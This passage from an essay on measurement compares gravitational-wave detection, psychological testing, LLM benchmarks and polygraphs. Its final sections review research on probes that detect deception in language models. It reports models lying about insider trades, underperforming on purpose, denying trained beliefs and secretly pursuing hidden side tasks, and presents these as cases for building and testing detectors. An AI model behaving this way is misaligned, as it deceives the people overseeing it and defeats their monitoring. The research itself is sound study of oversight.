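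4. Whether they arrive is the question the physicists started with.

This is close to Chang's problem of nomic measurement, except that the instrument takes the place of the law that links a reading to a quantity. The problem does not arise when everyone can see whether a device works. Collins's example is a laser powerful enough to vaporize concrete. In less obvious cases, he thinks no formal criterion can break the circle, and that scientists break it by negotiating, influenced in part by their careers and interests.

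In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had good reasons for their verdict. Weber's critics had exchanged data and programs and checked one another's results. They had sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, whereas Weber's preferred method of analysis missed such pulses, no matter who used it. When the critics applied that method to their own data, they still found no waves. Weber's analysis also contained the errors that Douglass and Garwin had exposed.

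Collins answers that calibration didn't have to settle the dispute, because one can always argue about whether an artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the pulses as a test. Weber partly did this when he conceded that his critics' method was better at finding short pulses but argued that the real ones were longer. Franklin grants in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is unusual, since in most experiments nobody doubts that the calibration signal is adequate.

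Collins is right that logic alone does not compel anyone to accept an artificial pulse. But rejecting it has consequences that others can check. Ronald Drever searched for longer pulses and found none. They would also make it even harder to explain why Weber's coincidences fell within a tenth of a second. Weber had suggested that a wave might release energy stored in the metal, which would make his bars more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever fed pulses too weak to detect into his own detector for two months, and none grew strong enough to register.

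Franklin's best evidence, though, does not depend on calibration. Whatever a gravitational wave looks like, records made four hours apart, or two streams of random numbers, should show no excess. Because the correct result is known, the regress does not arise. Such tests can show that a claimed detection is worthless, but they cannot show that a detector that passes them would respond to a real wave.

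Collins denies ever arguing that Weber's critics were irrational, and he and Franklin have since written about the dispute together. They still disagree about what ended it. Collins gives most weight to Garwin's rhetoric, which encouraged others to doubt Weber's results instead of their own, while Franklin gives most weight to the accumulation of negative results.

### LIGO and its false alarms

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has one detector at Hanford, Washington, and another about 3,000 kilometres away at Livingston, Louisiana. Each splits a laser beam between two perpendicular four-kilometre arms. Mirrors send the light back, and the brightness of the recombined beams shows whether one arm has become longer than the other. A strain of 10⁻²¹ changes the difference in arm length by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

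Long before LIGO detected anything, its physicists practised on artificial signals. In a hardware injection, they push the mirrors in the pattern that a wave from a particular source should produce. The fake signal then passes through the laser system, the electronics and the software just as a real one would. It skips only the step in which the wave itself moves the mirrors. Collins's objection still applies to that step, but this is a much smaller part of the process than in Weber's case. *On the “Direct Detection” of Gravitational Waves* (Elder, 2024) quotes a LIGO scientist who said of the detector, "since we built it, we know exactly how it works".

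LIGO uses Weber's delays on a much larger scale to measure how often noise alone imitates a signal. Light takes about a hundredth of a second to travel between the two sites. If analysts shift one detector's record by more than that, a real wave can't appear in both records at the same time, and each new shift supplies another stretch of data without shared signals. This null test can be repeated thousands of times and serves the same purpose as the random baselines that researchers use for sparse autoencoders. In one search for short bursts, 200 shifts of 24.9 days of data produced 13.1 years of background (Hayama, 2011). If four chance coincidences in that background are at least as strong as a candidate signal, noise produces one that strong about once every 3.3 years.

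However, time shifts miss any disturbance that strikes both detectors at once. Such a disturbance can create a false coincidence in the real data, but shifting the records separates the traces it left in each, so it adds nothing to the estimated background. Comparing clocks in a laboratory likewise misses any error they share. Weber's delays had the same weakness. Tyson examined four months of Weber's data and found that the events tended to coincide with disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. Weber answered that he had exposed his bars to much stronger fields without effect. LIGO's physicists have to look for shared disturbances separately, using magnetometers, seismometers and other sensors at each site.

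### The secret injection of 2010

Hardware injections and time shifts test equipment and software, but not the people who decide whether a signal is real. LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, therefore allowed a few members to add fake signals to the data without telling the others. They might add none, and the number was kept in a sealed envelope.

On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded what looked like a signal from two dense objects spiralling together. Physicists called it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. It did not qualify as a detection in the search for bursts of any shape, because noise could produce such an event once every 3.3 years and the threshold was once every eight years. In the search that compared the data with predicted merger waveforms, the figure was once in 7,000 years. According to LIGO, the teams looked for instrumental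 faults that could have affected widely separated sites together, and found no plausible one except a secret injection. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee reviewed the work, and the vote to publish was unanimous.

On 14 March 2011, in front of 300 colleagues and another 100 on a video link, the analysts opened the envelope and learned that their signal was a fake, added to the data as a test. They had found it at the right time, but they had inferred two black holes, while the envelope described a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky. Within hours they traced the discrepancies to the injection software, which used an outdated waveform and had the wrong sign for one detector. Once they allowed for both mistakes, they recovered the right values. They had read the data correctly, but the answer key was wrong. Answer keys can also be wrong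 when researchers plant hidden behaviours in language models.

The possibility of a fake also protected the physicists from their own expectations by giving each of them a reason to doubt what they already believed, as slides from LIGO (2017) point out. Someone hoping for a Nobel Prize had to remember that the event might be planted, and someone who suspected a fake still had to work as if it were real. But the exercise was fairly easy in other respects, because the signal was strong and both the fake and the search relied on waveforms calculated from general relativity. It showed that the collaboration could find the kind of signal it expected.

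### Real detections

On 14 September 2015, shortly after an upgrade, both LIGO detectors recorded a signal that rose in frequency from 35 to 250 cycles per second. According to LIGO's *New Territory*, one member first thought someone had injected it without flagging it, but nobody had. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott 2016) reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 24, which measures how strongly the signal matched a predicted waveform compared with the matches that noise produces. It also reports a false-alarm rate below one in 203,000 years.

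That figure came from only 16 days of data. By shifting the records millions of times, the analysts created about 608,000 years of background, which contained no chance event as strong as the signal. They divided that total by three because they had searched for three classes of signal. At the resulting rate, the chance that noise would produce such an event in 16 days is less than one in four million.

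The signal was strong enough to see without comparing it with any waveform. *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* (2016) shows that fairly simple physics then identifies the source. The way the frequency rose implies two objects of about 35 solar masses each. At its strongest, the wave completed about 150 cycles per second, and since each orbit produces two cycles, the objects were circling each other 75 times a second. Kepler's law gives their separation:

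R = (GM/ω²)^(1/3) ≈ 350 km,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the total mass of 70 Suns and ω is 2π × 75 per second. Ordinary stars of that mass are thousands of times too large to fit, but black holes are small enough.

Physicists also had evidence for gravitational waves that did not depend on LIGO. Since the 1970s, radio astronomers had watched a pair of neutron stars spiral toward each other at the rate expected if they were losing energy to the waves. That supported the theory but did not show that LIGO's mirrors would respond to them.

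Telescopes provided a more direct check. On 17 August 2017, LIGO and Virgo recorded the merger of two neutron stars, and a satellite detected a burst of gamma rays about 1.7 seconds after the signal ended. Within eleven hours, astronomers searching the area of sky indicated by the detectors found a new point of light in a galaxy about 130 million light years away. Telescopes share no mirrors, electronics or software with LIGO, so a common fault could hardly explain the agreement. Because the source was real, the agreement also answers Collins's objection better than any injection could.

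Physicists can now use the detectors to test the theory that helped them recognise their first signals. A merger signal detected on 14 January 2025 had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 80. *GW250114* (Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues, 2025) used it to test Stephen Hawking's area law, which holds that the total surface area of black holes cannot decrease. For a non-spinning black hole, the area is proportional to the square of the mass. The 2015 merger turned black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses into one of 62, so the total of the squared masses rose from 2,137 to 3,844. Spin makes the final area smaller than this suggests, but not by enough to reverse the increase.

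The 2025 signal was clear enough for physicists to estimate the black holes' total area before and after the merger from separate parts of it. The area had grown, as Hawking predicted. Physicists needed general relativity to convert each part of the signal into an area, but the two estimates could still have shown a decrease, so the measurement tested the theory even while relying on it.

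## Psychological tests

Psychologists who measure intelligence, anxiety or happiness have no theory as precise as general relativity, which let physicists calculate what a gravitational wave would do to a detector long before they detected one. Some of the things psychologists measure may not be single quantities. A questionnaire that gives a number for "anxiety" may measure one thing, several things mixed together, or mainly people's habits in answering questionnaires. Researchers who look for "deception" inside a language model run the same risk.

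The numbers are also hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 6 to 7. Measurement theorists still disagree about whether psychological attributes can be measured at all.

*A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) traces part of the difficulty to concepts that scientists borrow from everyday life. "Quality of life" has no sharp boundary. One medical study may score it mainly by pain and another by mobility, so their results aren't comparable. Some psychologists avoid the problem by declaring that IQ is just what IQ tests measure, which is Bridgman's solution for length. It has a similar drawback, because nobody can claim that a new test measures IQ without first showing that it gives the same values as the old one.

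### Reliability

A test is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when someone repeats it. Psychologists write each score as X = T + E, where T is the average score a person would get over endless repetitions and E is random error. Reliability is var(T)/var(X), the share of the variation in scores that is not random. Psychologists can estimate reliability by giving the test twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

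Random errors make two tests appear to agree less than they do. If the errors are independent, they widen the spread of each test's scores but add nothing to the covariance, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

The attenuation formula estimates the true correlation between two tests by dividing their observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) reprints data from H. S. Conrad, who tested people's knowledge of electrical facts with verbal questions and again with pictures. The two tests had reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.67, and they correlated 0.51. Since √(0.71 × 0.67) is 0.69, the tests would have correlated only 0.69 even if people's true scores on them agreed perfectly. The estimated true correlation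 is therefore 0.51/0.69, or 0.74. Conrad's two tests of mechanical facts had a higher observed correlation, 0.61, but they were also more reliable, at 0.89 and 0.82, so their estimated true correlation is slightly lower, at 0.71.

Like the three-cornered hat, the formula goes wrong if the two tests share errors, for example because people took both on the same bad day. The "true" score T also includes any error that repeats across tests. Bradburn and colleagues give the example of the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. Its symptom checklists are meant to make psychiatrists agree more often, but the manual is less useful for research, probably because people with the same diagnosis can have quite different underlying conditions. Reliability is a minimum requirement, including for the metrics that researchers use to score sparse autoencoders.

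### Construct validity

An employer can check an aptitude test against later job performance without having a view on what the test measures. There is no comparable outcome for checking a test of a trait such as rigidity. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots while copying a dotted figure are compulsively rigid. The psychologist checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so there is no reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the correct answer.

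A construct is an attribute that psychologists postulate and expect test scores to reflect. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws, some of which connect it to things people can observe. They called this a nomological network, a term that shares its Greek root, the word for law, with Chang's "nomic". A test gains construct validity when its scores match the network's predictions.

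In their invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further results favour anxiety. The scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt thinking. Patients with anxiety score higher than patients with depression, who score higher than healthy people. If the test measured ambition, the scores should also correlate with social class and career aims, but they hardly do.

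People may come to trust a test over the standard that first supported it, as they came to trust thermometers over touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence test gained acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, according to Cronbach and Meehl, if a child had an IQ score of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists would believe the score and ask what had held back his schoolwork or misled his teachers. The comparison with thermometers is a little generous to the tests, since psychologists had no fixed point like the temperature of melting ice.

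When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Psychoanalysts of the time linked paranoia to homosexuality, and some believed they could detect homosexuality from what patients saw in Rorschach inkblots. If paranoid patients showed no more of these signs than other people, either the signs or the theory of paranoia could be at fault. Duhem raised the same problem about De Luc's mixtures, but it is harder to resolve here. A physicist can often blame the less well-supported hypothesis, but Cronbach and Meehl thought that in most psychological cases neither the test nor the theory had enough support to settle which was wrong.

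Cronbach and Meehl therefore wanted new data from anyone who defended a test by changing the theory behind it. They also advised against using a test for final decisions about people until its predictions had held up, and judged that the Rorschach system as a whole had already failed. One of their own examples suggests that such rules are hard to enforce. Psychologists had built a personality scale called Psychopathic Deviate from the answers of hospital patients. High scorers later turned out to include hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl counted this in the scale's favour because clinicians who knew the test would readily have guessed all of it. But predictions written down beforehand would have been stronger evidence. A theory loose enough to cover both careless hunters and actors might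 also have been kept if the actors had scored low.

### Traits and methods

Scores can also correlate because of how psychologists collect them. On one reasoning test of the period, the score depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Two questionnaires that both give higher scores for this habit will correlate even if their designers meant to measure different traits.

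Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to detect this. An investigator measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares all the correlations, which together form a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The table uses figures from two studies they discuss. In one, 124 men training as clinical psychologists rated themselves, and teammates who had lived with them for six days also rated them. In the other, from 1934, schoolchildren judged one another and took a word-association test.

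| Correlation | A = assertive, B = serious (teammates' ratings and self-ratings) | A = courteous, B = honest (classmates' ratings and word test) |
|---|---|---|
| A with A, different methods | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| B with B, different methods | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| A by peers with B by the other method | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| B by peers with A by the other method | −0.15 | 0.14 |
| A with B, both by peers | −0.15 | 0.74 |
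| A with B, both by the other method | −0.05 | 0.27 |

The correlations in the top two rows measure how well different methods agree about the same trait. They should be clearly above zero and higher than those in the middle two rows, where both trait and method differ. Ideally they should also be higher than those in the bottom two rows, where only the method is the same. Campbell and Fiske add that the traits should relate to each other in a similar way whatever the methods.

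The trainees' ratings pass, but the schoolchildren's scores fail because they correlate far more by method than by trait. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, which on its own might suggest that the two traits go together. The word test gives almost no support for that, or for the idea that classmates were judging two separate traits. The word test was also very unreliable, at 0.28 for courtesy and 0.38 for honesty, but the scores still fail after correction with the attenuation formula. The correction raises the agreement between methods to 0.27 for courtesy and 0.22 for honesty, but it also raises the correlation between honesty as judged by classmates and courtesy on the word test to 0.30, which is higher than either.

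Most of the published matrices that Campbell and Fiske found resembled the schoolchildren's more than the trainees'. They called the picture "rather sorry" because method usually accounted for more of the variation than trait did, and few measures met all the requirements. The problem appeared even in experiments on rats. One investigator measured both hunger and thirst by how much each rat ran in an activity wheel. The two measures correlated 0.87. Given their reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.83, this implies a correlation of 1.00 without random error, which means the two measures would rank the rats identically.

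A test of "social intelligence" failed for a different reason. Its subtests on memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated 0.28 with one another on average, but 0.33 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness that used a different kind of task. These correlations provided no evidence that the test measured anything separate from general ability.

The trainees' study was among the best available, and 13 of its 22 traits did well in every comparison between self, teammates and staff. But one of its failures was that self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of talkativeness (0.48) than with their ratings of assertiveness (0.46).

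The matrix also works poorly if the methods are too similar. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61 per cent of the systematic variation in Conrad's scores came from something common to all four tests. About 21 per cent came from whether the questions were verbal or pictorial, and only about 11 per cent from whether they were mechanical or electrical. The common part might be workshop experience, but it might also be skill at multiple-choice tests, since all four used that format.

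### Whether the attribute exists

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gave a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because heating makes mercury expand. The definition does not mention networks or correlations.

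A measure can have the right correlations without meeting this definition. Suppose taller children in some population also happened to be more intelligent. Their heights would correlate with school marks and teachers' opinions much as intelligence test scores should, but a tape measure would still not be an intelligence test, because intelligence does not make children taller.

One reply is that the definition states what an investigator must establish but not how. Psychologists would still need much of the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl described, including experiments. For example, Stanley Porteus found that patients who had had brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the maze was the better measure of planning. This is the kind of causal argument the definition requires, but it depends on knowing that the surgery impaired planning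 and not attention.

In *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, Hood (2009) argues that tests can be valid in this causal sense only if some version of scientific realism is true. A psychologist who regards intelligence as a convenient summary of behaviour could therefore not call any intelligence test valid. In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) questions whether a causal link can make a test valid unconditionally. For example, if some pupils lose marks on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, the scores depend on reading as well as mathematical ability. The test meets the causal definition, yet it may work well for fluent readers and badly for others. The definition is therefore better as a minimum condition than as a complete account of what makes a test good.

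In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) find construct validation defensible in theory and compare it to Chang's account of temperature, but they think psychologists who measure well-being apply it so loosely that poor measures pass. A measure passes if its correlations with income, health, friendship and so on are "plausible". It is common sense both that money buys happiness and that it does not, so almost any correlation with income counts as plausible.

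The Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular five-question survey, gained support from a correlation of 0.43 between its scores and ratings from interviews with 53 elderly people. Answers to questions about life satisfaction tend to follow material prosperity, while answers to questions about mood are more closely related to having friends and being treated with respect. Psychologists accept both as measures of well-being and cannot determine from statistics alone which is better. Another popular questionnaire includes items for feeling "attentive" and "alert" but none for feeling joyful, sad or anxious. Its designers used statistics to shorten a long list of English mood words, without a theory of which moods matter.

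Cronbach and Meehl had warned against passing off rationalizations as validation, so this criticism applies more to their successors than to them. The multitrait-multimethod matrix also makes results harder to explain away, because it requires some correlations to be low. But neither the warning nor the matrix helps much when nobody knows how strongly well-being should correlate with income, which is often what the researchers hope to find out. Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to also explain why the thing they measure matters for well-being. Doing so would have exposed the missing moods, though Alexandrova and Haybron admit that philosophers disagree about what well-being is.

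### Benchmarks for language models

AI developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks are named after constructs such as "reasoning" or "safety". For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review's reliability was moderate. On 46 articles that reviewers coded twice, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

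*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the multitrait-multimethod approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. As expected, models that were better at refusing harmful requests were also more likely to refuse harmless ones. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

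Their clearest case against a single benchmark concerns BBQ, which tests for social bias. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so a model's score may improve because it reasons better rather than because it is less biased. Yet companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

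## Lie detectors for people and for language models

US government agencies have used the polygraph to help decide whom to trust with nuclear secrets, although nobody has established what it measures. An examiner records a person's breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while the person answers questions. None of these is in itself a sign of lying, so the examiner has to infer from the recordings whether an answer was a lie. AI researchers make a similar inference when they train a probe to detect deception from a language model's activations.

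### What the polygraph measures

In a criminal investigation, the polygraph examiner usually mixes questions about the crime, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", with comparison questions, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" The comparison questions are broad and embarrassing enough that most people feel uneasy when they answer no. The examiner expects a guilty person to react more strongly to the questions about the crime, and an innocent person to the comparison questions. Comparing the two reactions also accounts for some people sweating more than others.

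But an innocent suspect may well be more afraid of the question that could send him to prison. The US National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars if others believe them guilty, or if they belong to a stigmatised group. People can also deliberately change every recorded signal, and trained spies have more reason than most to learn how. The Council found no serious attempt to establish the polygraph's construct validity, and no sign that a century of research had produced a theory of why liars should react differently.

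The Council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, most of which used mock crimes. All 57 concerned specific incidents, and only four imitated employee screening. Most of the relevant research was too weak to have won a grant from the main US science funders. The Council still concluded that a test about a specific incident detects lies at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people who haven't been trained to beat it. It thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in real investigations than in the studies, and even lower in screening.

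### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The agencies had not waited for such evidence. The US Department of Energy began planning its first polygraph screening programme in March 1999, after investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, of espionage. The programme was to cover about 800 employees, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003). Congress extended it to 13,000 in October 1999 and to about 20,000 in 2000.

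The National Research Council calculated what screening on this scale could achieve, assuming an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than the polygraph can deliver. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Researchers who test probes call this measure AUROC. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies.

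| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to avoid false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the stricter setting on the left, an employee who fails has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. The test does carry information, because spies fail five times as often as loyal employees (80 per cent against 16 per cent). But failing only multiplies the odds of being a spy by five, and those odds start at 1 to 999. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The Council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph.

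Failing a polygraph is much stronger evidence of guilt when suspects are questioned about a specific crime, which is the use its defenders have the best case for. If half of 100 suspects are guilty, 40 guilty people and 8 innocent ones fail at the same threshold, so 83 per cent of those who fail are guilty. The questions are also clearer. A suspect knows whether he took a file home yesterday, whereas an employee asked if he has ever revealed classified information may not know what counts. Practitioners add that studies using mock crimes understate the test's accuracy, because participants with nothing at stake have little to fear. The National Research Council found no convincing theory or clear evidence for this, and judged that the studies overstated accuracy.

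### Why experience did not correct the polygraph

Examiners could point to many people who failed the test and then confessed. Such cases are weak evidence of accuracy, because the test result affects who confesses. Suppose an examiner tosses a coin for each of 100 guilty suspects, interrogates the 50 who "fail" and obtains 25 confessions. All 25 confessions match the coin's result. The 50 who "pass" go home, and no one records the mistakes. An innocent person who fails can seldom prove their innocence, so that error usually goes unrecorded too.

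The National Research Council found this kind of bias in the field studies. It also found that some examiners already knew the evidence against the suspect. Agencies that screened their employees did not collect results in a form that allowed anyone to check the test's accuracy. They also disagreed about whether the test was meant to catch spies or to draw out admissions, however minor.

Even an inaccurate polygraph may be useful, since people who believe in it may confess or decide not to apply for a sensitive job. But the Council knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inactive machine they believe is working. It worried most that security officials who believed in the test might relax other precautions once an employee had passed. Six years later, the Congressional Research Service report *Polygraph Use by the Department of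 Energy* (2009) still listed options for Congress ranging from expanding the programme to ending it.

### Building a deception probe

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it and describe the procedure:

1. Take a statement of fact and place it after an instruction to be honest, then place the same statement after an instruction to be deceptive.
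2. Cut off the end of the statement and record the model's activations on the last few words that remain, at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations recorded under the two instructions.
4. To judge a new reply, average the classifier's score over the whole reply, and flag it if the average exceeds a threshold. Choose the threshold so that the probe flags 1 per cent of ordinary, harmless replies.

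Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on situations unlike its training data. In one, a model plays a trading bot that trades on an inside tip against company policy, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. Others involved role-play and deliberate underperformance on tests. The researchers reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

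Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published result only by copying an apparent error in the code, which calculated the threshold from the scores of single words instead of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-play set fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. Much of the headline result therefore depended on the threshold, since the probe had not changed.

A more basic problem is that the training data contain no lies. The same words appear under both instructions, and the label records only which instruction came before them. A probe trained on such pairs could learn to recognise deception, or it could learn to recognise an instruction to misbehave.

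### What counts as a lie

A better label requires a fact about the model that nobody can look up. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers have almost no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

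One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs to relieve itself, when it really wants to play, may have learned only that whining opens the door. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. Role-play is another difficulty. One prompt in the MASK test set casts the model as a secret service agent who must report to the President after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. This suggests that it was playing a character, and an actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't lying to the audience.

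A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. By contrast, Gemini dropped the MASK roles as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini really believed that it was Qwen, its answer was a mistake rather than a lie.

Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model believes to be false. These statements are easier to label, but targeting them changes the detector's purpose. The table applies three possible labels to cases like these.

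| Case | Told to lie? | Contradicts what the model otherwise says or was told? | Trying to mislead someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repeats a true fact after an instruction to be deceptive | Yes | No | No sign of it |
| Model in the role of a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Gemini, told that it is Qwen, says it is Qwen | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Trading bot denies having had a tip | No | Yes | Perhaps, unless it is role-playing |
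| Trading bot gives a true but misleading account | No | No | Yes |

Data sets combine these labels in different ways. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a setting in Liars' Bench, a widely used collection, where a reply counts as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. A probe can do well on that label and still be useless for detecting a true but misleading account. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors often fail when applied to a different type of lie, particularly if the transcript does not reveal the lie.

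### Probes that detect something else

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked whether eight earlier probes were following truth or something that usually goes with it. They gave models roles such as flat-earther or medieval physician, and collected false answers in those roles and true answers from the ordinary assistant. Most of the probes told the two apart fairly well, but they could have done so from the role alone. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same role instruction, the AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe in Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.86 to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

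Another of their tests shows that several probes were detecting compliance with instructions rather than honesty. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. It gives either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the right brackets. Seven of the eight probes mostly rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The eighth also gave reversed results on several other tests. The probes had learned to detect compliance because honest replies in the training data usually comply with what the model is supposed to do. Polygraphs have a similar flaw, since fear can produce the same readings as lying.

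This problem was partly fixable, unlike the polygraph's. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which the false answer was the obedient one, and it scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same role instruction. They expect that other confusions remain, and a result from the newer model Gemma 4 supports this. In that model, one of the older probes passed all three of their tests for specific confusions almost perfectly, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same role instruction.

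### Lies that nobody asked for

Developers worry mainly about lies that a model tells without being instructed to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found that a probe recognised instructed lies almost perfectly in two Llama models but did little or no better than guessing on spontaneous ones. Some of the labels are doubtful, though, and at least one of the probe's misses is hard to call a failure. In that example, an AI system that handles donated goods tells a religious leader that shipments containing hidden explosives passed its checks undetected. This reply is labelled a lie, but the reply labelled truthful discloses the same thing, and the probe gave both a 9 per cent probability of being a lie.

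*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports better results, using different scenarios and a single model. A probe trained on instructed lies achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.) But when the task also included classifying the type of deception, a probe trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16 per cent of fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions.

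Cooney and colleagues tried to obtain more reliably labeled lies by training models to hold a belief and deny it. One model assumes that its user is a woman. It uses the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. All the detectors in the table did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

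| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because the test included only lies that the reasoning had already revealed. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying problem is circular, since proving that a model is lying requires a lie detector that already works on it.

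### A larger training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues report the strongest results so far in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with each transcript labelled by whether the model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. At test time, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

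Researchers tested the probes on AI agents that worked on one task while secretly carrying out another. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that judged the agent by its actions alone, and it cost far less to run. A probe also distinguished, with an AUROC of 0.995, between two models that could not be told apart by their text because both gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely.

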